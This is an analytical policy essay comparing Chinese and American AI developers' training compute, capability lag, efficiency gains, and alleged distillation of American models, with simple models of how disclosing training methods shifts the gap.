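By the usual formula, V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026) makes similar calculations for two other Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meituan's LongCat 2.0. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many tokens it used, so Cunningham assumes the same 35 trillion as LongCat. The figures for R1 and for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, come from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and the rest come from Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

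| Model | Developer | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI (US) | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Good |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic (US) | 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI (US) | 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low |
| o1 | OpenAI (US) | 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance (China) | 2024 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Good |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 2026 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Assumes 35 trillion tokens |
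| LongCat 2.0 | Meituan (China) | 2026 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | From disclosed figures |
| V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | From disclosed figures |
| R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Epoch's estimate |

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with about 1/47 as much compute as Grok-3, a model from the year before. That ratio exaggerates DeepSeek's skill, since everyone's methods improved in the meantime and Epoch thinks Grok-3 was inefficient for its size. R1 and o1 are closer in time, and R1 took about a tenth as much compute as o1, though that figure rests on a guess about o1.

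The table omits the American leaders of late 2026 because Epoch's list stops in mid-2025. The list gives no training compute figure even for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Epoch relies elsewhere on a link between benchmark scores and compute that doesn't hold for reasoning models. The Chinese figures also leave out a growing amount of compute, because the formula doesn't count reinforcement learning. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro on K3, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model received substantially more reinforcement learning than K3.

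### Comparing whole budgets

A developer's total compute is probably a better guide to the hardware gap than the compute used in its final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that final runs made up only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments and other research, where a developer with few chips is also at a disadvantage.

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs*. OpenAI outspent them by even more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending has since reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch also estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch's *Geopolitics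 of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

DeepSeek doesn't publish its total, but a transcript of a private meeting with investors leaked in July 2026. In it the founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to some 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham finds that ratio reasonable for running models, but estimates that in training one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips, which would make the allocation equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. A training run the size of Kimi K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, and around five days on the same number of GB300s.

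DeepSeek has Nvidia chips too, and nobody outside the company knows how many, so some of its apparent efficiency could come from undeclared hardware. Epoch reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia, although the data don't show whether DeepSeek received any of them.

### How many months behind?

If only compute mattered, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be far behind. The usual measure of the gap is how long ago the leader had an equally good model.

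Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates this from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 368. Other measures give quite different answers:

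| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro and the best closed models, reasoning tests only | 3 to 6 months |
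| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Epoch's figures use its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The average for open-weight models covers only 2026, while the average for Chinese models goes back to 2023 and so includes a time when China was further behind. The two groups also differ, since some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models are American. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison.

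The measured lag also depends on which date is used for K3.1 Pro. Raschka's figure of 93 days includes the 29 days since Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, when the lag was 64 days. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, when the lag was 52 days. All these figures leave out models that the leaders have built but not released, so the true lag is probably longer.

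The choice of tests may matter most. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks and finds that the lag is about twice as long on the 8 with private questions as on the others. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by letting them slip into the training data, and a trailing developer that wants attention has good reason to do this. The private tests may instead happen to cover skills that open-weight models are worse at.

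Even indexes from the same company can disagree. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that when the model came out, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on another index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of tax work from Surge AI, which sells training data, shows a much wider gap between American and Chinese models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1.2% and Kimi K3 none. But GPT-6 Astra passed only 4.8%, so scores on the benchmark differ about as much among American models as between American and Chinese ones.

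### Turning months into a multiplier

A lag in months says nothing by itself about methods. But there is a rough way to get from one to the other, using the estimate that CSIS took from Epoch AI, that effective compute at the frontier was growing 13.8-fold a year. A developer t months behind then has less effective compute than the leader by a factor of

G = 13.8^(t/12)

If the trailing developer has a tenth of the leader's physical compute, something else must make up the difference by a factor of 10/G.

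| Lag | Gap in effective compute (G) | Multiplier relative to the leader (10/G) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| 4 months | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 7 months | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 9 months | 7.2 | 1.4 |

The answer depends heavily on the assumed lag. Better methods have closed most of a tenfold gap if the lag is three months, but little of it if the lag is nine. The growth rate is an old estimate, and the tenfold gap is a round number. If the gap is twentyfold, every multiplier in the last column doubles.

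These multipliers are upper limits on what the trailing side's own methods contribute, because they also include any gains from distillation and undeclared chips. The multiplier of 4 in the earlier example is therefore possible but somewhat high.

This result is in some tension with the regression, in which DeepSeek was less efficient than OpenAI. The regression covers an earlier period and relies on guesses about OpenAI's compute. If those guesses are too high, as Epoch's figure for GPT-4.5 suggests, OpenAI was more efficient than the regression implies, and the tension is greater. The tension more likely arises because the lag in 2026 is shorter than better methods alone can explain, or because Chinese developers have improved since the sample ended.

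### Was DeepSeek ahead of the trend?

Commentators drew opposite lessons from V3 and R1 within days of each other. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that scarcity fosters innovation. In its account, export controls forced Chinese engineers to use chips efficiently, while American companies felt little pressure to do so because they could always buy more. On this view, China will have both good hardware and better methods once it can make its own advanced chips.

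Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim argue the other side in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They point out that algorithmic progress had been halving the compute needed for a given result about every eight months for 12 years, so somebody was bound to train a model like V3 cheaply. They add that a company with hundreds of thousands of chips can use the same discoveries to build something stronger, and may already have made them in private. Dario Amodei similarly holds that companies put such savings into smarter models.

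Whether V3's compute saving was on trend depends on which model it is compared with. RAND calls V3 a "GPT-4-level" model. The online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it level with Claude 3 Opus, and SemiAnalysis found it almost level with GPT-4o. Epoch has compute estimates for all three of these comparison models, so we can compare V3's saving with what the eight-month trend predicts.

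| Model that V3 matched | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | V3's saving | Saving expected from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 times | 6.2 times |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 times | 2.2 times |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 times | 1.8 times |

V3's training efficiency was almost exactly on trend if we compare it with GPT-4, twice the trend if we compare it with Claude 3 Opus, and about six times the trend if we compare it with GPT-4o. The GPT-4 comparison favors RAND's case too much, because V3 outperformed GPT-4. The other two rely on compute estimates that Epoch inferred from benchmark scores. DeepSeek was probably a few times as efficient as the trend, which is impressive but not nearly enough to make chips unimportant.

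Moonshot AI's later progress looks more ordinary. *Kimi K3* reports a gain in scaling efficiency of about 2.5 times over Kimi K2, released a year earlier, which is close to the 2.8 times predicted by the eight-month trend.

### Does scarcity help?

RAND also argues against Brookings that if having less compute led to better innovation, startups with few chips would lead the field, and they don't. That doesn't seem to follow, because scarcity could make a company more efficient without making it efficient enough to lead. DeepSeek's latent attention and its 8-bit training seem to be responses to a shortage of hardware.

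Epoch AI takes the idea more seriously in *Keeping up with the GPTs*. A developer short of compute may be more willing to risk an unproven method, because it would lose less from a failed training run than the leader would. But finding good methods takes experiments, which need compute. The leaders also pay better, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. And many of the biggest advances, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of chips. Epoch concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the whole difference, though it admits that the evidence is thin.

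Brookings predicted that the controls wouldn't stop Chinese developers from staying within months of the frontier, and nearly two years later that has proved right. But Chinese developers haven't taken the lead. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American. In April 2026, Epoch guessed that the gaps in total compute and in capability had both stayed about the same. That is roughly what one would expect if compute is still a constraint and both sides keep improving their methods at a similar pace.

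RAND also argued that export controls need time to work. DeepSeek had bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the first controls and trained V3 on H800s, which were allowed at the time, so its early success was a poor test of the controls. Liang called the chip embargo the company's main constraint.

### Signs of shortage in 2026

Chinese developers have had trouble serving the models they build. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). DeepSeek told customers that V4-Pro's price should fall significantly once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems became widely available in the second half of the year, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Week the Race Happened*.

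Cunningham's estimates suggest why DeepSeek would say this. Demand for its models was between 3 and 10 trillion tokens a day. Its 16,000 Huawei chips could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion a day if they mostly ran the small V4-Flash, which is enough to meet that demand. If they ran only the large V4-Pro, they could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion, which might not be enough.

Demand for AI chips exceeds supply worldwide, according to Epoch, and a popular new model can overwhelm an American company too. But American companies can add compute more easily. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, while Chinese developers depend on Huawei's limited output and whatever Nvidia chips they can buy or rent. Chips used to serve customers are also unavailable for experiments, so a popular model can slow work on the next one.

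## How much of the trailing side's efficiency comes from copying the leader's outputs?

The multipliers inferred from the lag of Chinese models are upper limits, partly because they include whatever those models gained through distillation. A developer that trains on a rival's outputs gets more capability from its own compute, but this isn't a method the rival would want. The argument about disclosure therefore depends on how much of the developer's advantage comes from distillation.

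### Why copying looks like efficiency

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains its own "student" model on the answers. A developer that owns the teacher, or has a licence to an open one, can also train the student on the teacher's internal activity, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An outsider who uses the teacher over the internet gets only its text output.

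The leader's outputs are valuable to a trailing developer because the leader has already done the work of finding them. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1 of 50 attempts. In reinforcement learning, it must write about 50 solutions to get one correct example to learn from. A model trained on the leader's correct solution skips the other 49 attempts, and its developer skips the experiments that made the leader's model good.

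In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought the model to 47% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Training it on R1's answers brought it to 72.6% with much less compute.

The usual formula for training compute leaves out the work of generating copied text, which happens on the chips that serve the teacher. If a developer trained a model like V3 on 400 billion tokens of such text, the formula would give 6 × 37 billion × 400 billion ≈ 8.9 × 10²² FLOP for the student, less than 3% of V3's training compute.

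Besides having teacher models write answers, developers use them to clean datasets and to grade a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. This grading becomes more valuable as tasks get harder, because a short program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a student has correctly converted a large program to another language.

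### What OpenAI and Anthropic allege

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after R1 came out, according to the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and had found new ways to hide this.

Anthropic has published the most figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the February figures, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the September ones. The June figure comes from a letter that Reuters saw, described in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. An exchange is one request to Claude and its reply.

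| Accused developer | Period of the traffic (2026 where dated) | Exchanges, at least | Date of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February | 150,000 | February |
| Moonshot | Before 23 February | 3.4 million | February |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February | 13 million | February |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | September |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | June |
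| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | September |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | September |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | September |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | September |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures shouldn't be added together. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says these companies got it through resellers and thousands of fraudulent accounts. It also accuses SenseTime, another Chinese developer, of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

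On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts since early July to extract its models' reasoning, which OpenAI hides from users. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) reports 16,000 such requests from 4,000 accounts. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

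The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to requests for comment in June or September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters in November. Their silence isn't much evidence, because lawyers would probably advise it whether or not the allegations were true.

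### What the evidence supports

Anthropic can count the requests that reach its servers, so the totals are probably about right. Tying the requests to a company is harder. Anthropic relied on internet addresses, payment methods and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It expresses high confidence, but outsiders can't check the underlying records, and Anthropic competes with the accused companies and campaigns for export controls. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports some support from outside the companies, a paper in which eight researchers from seven institutions implicated Moonshot's Kimi models and Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

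How much the copied text improved the models is much less certain. Anthropic says these developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. The number of exchanges doesn't establish this, since many served other purposes. Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, presented the replies as Kimi's, and saved at least some of them for training. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded requests too. Forwarding requests spares a developer's scarce chips, but it improves the developer's model only if the replies go into training. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure, which is more like getting engineering help than copying a model.

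CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS observes that even a third of this would far exceed the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 billion tokens. But DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the exchanges, or only 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens at Lambert's estimated rate of tokens per exchange.

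The same rate gives 113 to 303 billion tokens for DeepSeek's traffic in July. That is still less than 1% of the 45 trillion tokens used to train V4.1-Flash, although a token of expert reasoning in fine-tuning is worth far more than a token of ordinary web text. There may also have been undetected campaigns.

CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake if distillation didn't help. That is a good reason to think it does, but it doesn't show how much. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the copied data, as CNAS acknowledges, and no outside analyst has the data or the money to do that. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding than on abstract puzzles, perhaps because coding is easier to copy or because their developers concentrate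 on skills that customers pay for.

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, so the July traffic could have helped only V4.1-Flash and later models. The main allegation about V3 and R1 comes from OpenAI. In written testimony to a House committee, Yusuf Mahmood calls R1 the product of the first highly publicized distillation attack and notes that DeepSeek described using external data to improve the model. "External data" could mean many things besides a rival's outputs.

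DeepSeek used its own R1 model as a teacher for V3. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include text from OpenAI's models. It adds that some of the pages contained many answers from those models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. Any developer that collects text from the web now faces the same problem, including American ones.

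Some of DeepSeek's savings can't come from copying, because the mixture-of-experts design, compressed cache and 8-bit arithmetic save the same resources whoever wrote the training text. Copying may, however, help explain how well a model performs for its training compute, for example when V3 matched Llama with less than a tenth of the compute. A reasonable guess is that distillation from American models explains little of V3's efficiency and more of the reasoning and coding skills of Chinese models in 2026, but nobody has the evidence to estimate what percentage of those skills it explains.

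### Have tighter safeguards slowed Chinese developers?

American developers made distillation harder during 2026. Claude now summarizes its reasoning, which makes the text less useful for training another model. Anthropic has also improved its detection of distillation and asks some suspicious users to verify their identity. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American outputs, these changes should slow them down.

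There are signs of this. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November and missed the date, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One anonymous source blamed the safeguards in part. That is thin evidence, and the delay has several other possible explanations:

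- **Size.** GLM-5.5 is four times as large as the 750-billion-parameter model behind Zhipu's latest release, and large training runs often slip.
- **Hardware.** Zhipu has partly switched on a data centre with Chinese chips, which are harder to train on. If any of GLM-5.5's training moved there, that could have cost time.
- **Export rules.** The restriction on overseas computing took effect on 19 November. It came too late to explain why Zhipu had fallen behind before then, but the same source said it could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.
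- **Less urgency.** On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters thanks to a new design. If so, Zhipu has less need to hurry, and it can still make progress with methods of its own.

A person at Zhipu might also prefer to blame American safeguards for a delay that had more to do with Zhipu's engineering.

Moonshot's behaviour is more telling. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays Reuters' report that the company switched to those models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. It presumably wouldn't have looked for replacements if the outputs were worthless. The switch also shows that one company's safeguards achieve little while others offer good substitutes. Anthropic says Zhipu similarly gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills and turned to an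 older Claude model and another American company's best model, because it judged their safeguards weaker.

The only estimate of a slowdown comes from Moonshot, which expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. There is no comparable estimate for losing access to teacher models. If Chinese developers do fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the restrictions on chips or on teacher models were responsible, because both tightened at about the same time.

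### Losing a method and exposing a dependence

In the earlier example, the leader had 10 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the trailing developer had 2 × 10²⁵ with a multiplier of 4. Suppose a factor of 2 comes from the trailing developer's own methods and another factor of 2 from distilling the leader's models. Real gains don't multiply this neatly, but the example shows what the trailing developer could lose through disclosure. Effective compute is in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

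| | Leader | Trailing developer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before disclosure | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Leader adopts the methods | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Leader stops the distillation | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Leader does both | 20 | 4 | 5 |

The gap doubles whether the leader adopts the trailing developer's methods or the distillation stops, but only the second reduces what the trailing developer can build. It widens the leader's lead without otherwise benefiting the leader. The loss would mainly affect future models, since a student model keeps what it has already learned. The factor of 2 also wouldn't disappear immediately because, as CNAS notes, other Chinese models can serve as teachers.

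The leader would learn little about training from a distiller's records, because it already has the teacher model, including the reasoning it hides from everyone else. At most, it might learn to choose questions better. But it could also use the records to confirm who was behind the traffic and to identify which outputs had helped the student most and so deserved the most protection.

One form of protection would alter the leader's text so that it harms models trained on it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tests a method in which the teacher model first reasons well, then rewrites its reasoning to make it worse for training. Two students with 4 and 8 billion parameters performed worse after training on the altered text. Asking the teacher for flawed reasoning in one step had little effect, and students stayed within 3% of their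 usual accuracy. Both students were tiny by current standards, and a large developer might notice the damaged text and filter it out.

Proof of distillation could also bring penalties. CNAS recommends that the US government bar American companies from serving Chinese developers that distil their models, and impose full financial sanctions on those developers if they continue. It adds that using fraudulent credentials may already violate American criminal law. A developer that had distilled an American model would therefore have reason to resist any inspector who had to report where the training data came from, even one who could be trusted to keep its methods secret.

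A developer that hasn't copied anyone could use the same records to help prove it. One that has copied may have less left to hide than it seems, because the leader can see much of the traffic on its own servers. Anthropic, for example, banned accounts and changed its models without any agreement on disclosure.

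## Who gains more when an efficient method becomes known?

A leader would learn little from a record of the outputs a trailing developer had copied from it, but it could benefit from that developer's original methods because it could use them on far more chips. How much disclosing those methods hurts the trailing developer depends on what each side can do with them once both have them.

### Cheaper capabilities and better models

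An improvement in efficiency lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance (the access effect) and raises the performance that a given budget can achieve (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues illustrate both with image recognition. Training a model that correctly classified 93% of the images in a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, thanks to better chips as well as better methods. Someone with $1,000 to spend in 2021 could also train a better model than the same money bought in 2017.

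Suppose a new capability requires a level of performance that no developer can reach at first. As efficiency improves, a large investor reaches it first, then a company with a moderate budget, then an individual. By the time the individual gets there, the large investor's models are far beyond that level, so the capability has spread but the investor has kept its lead. A real example of a large investor reaching new capabilities first is GPT-4, the first training run to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, which showed new abilities in mathematics and coding.

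The example assumes that budgets stay constant and that every developer can use every improvement. Pilz and colleagues think small developers fare worse than this in practice. Large investors have raised their budgets faster than anyone else, and they can hire the researchers most likely to discover better methods. These investors also publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but gave almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished methods reach other developers mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change jobs.

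DeepSeek is a harder case, because it had few chips but found some methods that the leaders didn't have. The effect of disclosure then depends on which methods each side knows that the other doesn't.

### A model with secrets on both sides

The numbers in this model are illustrative. The leader has 100 units of compute and the trailing side has 10. Each side has a private multiplier, which is the compute multiplier from methods the other side lacks. Methods that both sides already use don't affect the comparison. The leader's private multiplier is 3 and the trailing side's is 4. Suppose for now that either side can use the other's methods without loss, and that the two sets of methods combine fully, so a developer with both gets a multiplier of 3 × 4 = 12.

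| | Leader's effective compute | Trailing side's effective compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody discloses | 100 × 3 = 300 | 10 × 4 = 40 | 7.5 |
| Only the trailing side discloses | 100 × 12 = 1,200 | 40 | 30 |
| Only the leader discloses | 300 | 10 × 12 = 120 | 2.5 |
| Both disclose | 1,200 | 120 | 10 |

If both sides disclose, they end up with the same methods and only the difference in hardware remains. Write C for compute and m for the private multiplier, with L for the leader and T for the trailing side. The ratio before disclosure is

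R = (C_L / C_T) × (m_L / m_T)

and after mutual disclosure it is C_L / C_T. Mutual disclosure therefore widens the gap only if m_T is larger than m_L, which means that the trailing side must have the better private methods.

If the leader has the better methods, the result is the opposite. With private multipliers of 6 for the leader and 2 for the trailing side, the ratio starts at 600 to 20, or 30, and mutual disclosure reduces it to 10. A trailing side in this position should welcome the exchange. Mertens and colleagues found in a regression that DeepSeek was less efficient than OpenAI, which fits this case better than the one in the table.

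Gundlach and colleagues found that separate gains often don't multiply fully. This reduces the ratio after one-sided disclosure but not after mutual disclosure. Suppose the two sets of methods together are worth 8 instead of 12. If only the trailing side discloses, the ratio rises to 20 instead of 30. If both sides disclose, the ratio is still 10, because both get the same 8.

At the growth rate that CSIS took from Epoch AI, 13.8-fold a year, a ratio of 7.5 is a lag of about 9 months, 10 is between 10 and 11 months, and 30 is more than 15 months. In the illustration, mutual disclosure therefore sets the trailing side back by a little over a month relative to the leader, and one-sided disclosure by about six months. Mutual disclosure also triples the trailing side's effective compute, from 40 units to 120. A company that cares mainly about the quality of its own models might accept that trade,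 but a government worried about a military rival might not.

There is a more general form of the rule. Let a be the factor that the leader gains from the trailing side's methods, and b the factor that the trailing side gains from the leader's. Then

new ratio = old ratio × a / b

With full portability, a equals m_T and b equals m_L. In practice, a method may be worth more or less to the developer that receives it than to the one that invented it.

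### Does a method do more for the leader?

Suppose a university publishes a method that neither side had, with a multiplier of 4. In the illustration, the leader's effective compute rises from 300 to 1,200, a gain of 900 units, and the trailing side's rises from 40 to 160, a gain of 120. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) argues similarly, by analogy, that if Henry Ford had made his cars go ten times as far on the same fuel, large oil reserves would have become more valuable.

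This is a good reason to want more chips, but it doesn't show that the leader pulls ahead. Performance rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, as in the equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted. If

P = k × log₁₀(effective compute)

then a multiplier of 4 adds k × log₁₀ 4, or about 0.6k, to the performance of both sides. The leader's advantage in performance is exactly what it was before.

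When the trailing developer discloses a method it already uses, the leader extends its lead because only the leader has learned something. A stronger claim is that the same method helps the leader more than it helps a developer with few chips. That is true only if the method's gains grow with compute or if equal improvements in performance have unequal consequences.

Thresholds are one such reason, and which side they favour depends on whether the leader already has the capability. Suppose an important capability appears at an effective compute of 1,000. In the illustration, neither side has it at first, and only the leader has it after mutual disclosure. Pilz and colleagues expect this pattern whenever an improvement first unlocks a capability, and note that the leader may then have a temporary monopoly. If the threshold is instead 100, the leader already has the capability, and mutual disclosure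 brings it to the trailing side.

An application can also have a ceiling beyond which better performance has little use. Models for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a more efficient one. In such cases, a new method helps the trailing developer catch up but does little for a leader already at the ceiling. General-purpose AI models don't seem to be near this kind of ceiling.

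When developers compete for a single prize, equal improvements can also be worth more to one than to another. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a slightly faster trader can take most of the profit. They add that an early leader may keep its customers after its technical lead has shrunk, because its models are already built into products people use. But if both sides improve equally, the leader would have won without the new method. The method makes the leader's win more valuable only if the prize grows, for example because better models attract more customers.

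### Gains that grow with compute

Scale-dependent gains provide a more direct argument, and Gundlach and colleagues have the most detailed evidence for them. They tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times as compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small Transformer, such as newer ways to encode word order or normalize the numbers passing through the model, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Removing most of these improvements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Even with generous allowances for improvements they hadn't tested, they could account for a total gain of less than 100-fold at that scale.

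They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and fitted a curve to the results:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the model's error in predicting text, 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model can avoid, and A is a constant. The exponent α shows how quickly more compute reduces the error. It was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a Transformer therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. Its multiplier is C divided by that amount, so

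f(C) ∝ C^0.28

Every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. But an early version of the Transformer had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, so the refinements made since 2017 evidently help by about the same factor at any size.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to the compute budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which developers adopted in 2022, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and all other refinements together contributed 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithmic progress over the whole period may have improved efficiency by a factor of only about 20. They conclude that developers with large budgets have gained much more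 from better algorithms than developers with small budgets.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The experiments used very small models, and a more carefully tuned LSTM might have done better. The study stops in 2023 and has no experiments on training data, mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning. It also counts only FLOP, so it would not capture savings from a method like DeepSeek's overlapping of communication and computation.

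It is also less directly relevant to disclosure than it looks. The Transformer has been public since 2017, so today's gap already includes whatever extra benefit the leader gets from it. The effect of disclosure depends on whether the gains from a trailing developer's secret methods grow with compute. Most of the individual refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested did not have such gains, and an ordinary trade secret is probably more like one of those than like the Transformer.

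Mixture-of-experts, one of the main ideas in DeepSeek's models, does seem to become more valuable with scale. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group compared mixture-of-experts models with ordinary ones, training over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They found that the design's compute multiplier rises as a power of the training budget, and also rises as the model uses a smaller share of its experts on each token.

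They predicted a multiplier of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP for a model that activates 3.1% of its experts. To check this, they trained a model with 0.85 billion active parameters and an ordinary one with 6.1 billion, each on a trillion tokens. The smaller model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. By the usual formula, training the smaller model took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/1,900 of V4-Pro's, so the size of the advantage at the frontier is still an extrapolation.

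Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that this is probably too low, citing Tian and colleagues as well as another study that found a factor of 20 at only 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates differ too much to support a precise figure. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning works better at scale, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reinforce its successes. It calls the evidence suggestive but inconclusive.

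In the illustration, suppose the trailing side's methods are worth 4 at its own scale but 6 at the leader's, while the leader's methods are worth 3 to the leader but only 2 to a developer with a tenth of the compute. Mutual disclosure then raises the ratio from 7.5 to 7.5 × 6 / 2 = 22.5, more than twice the hardware ratio. Even a fair exchange can therefore leave the trailing side much further behind when gains depend on scale.

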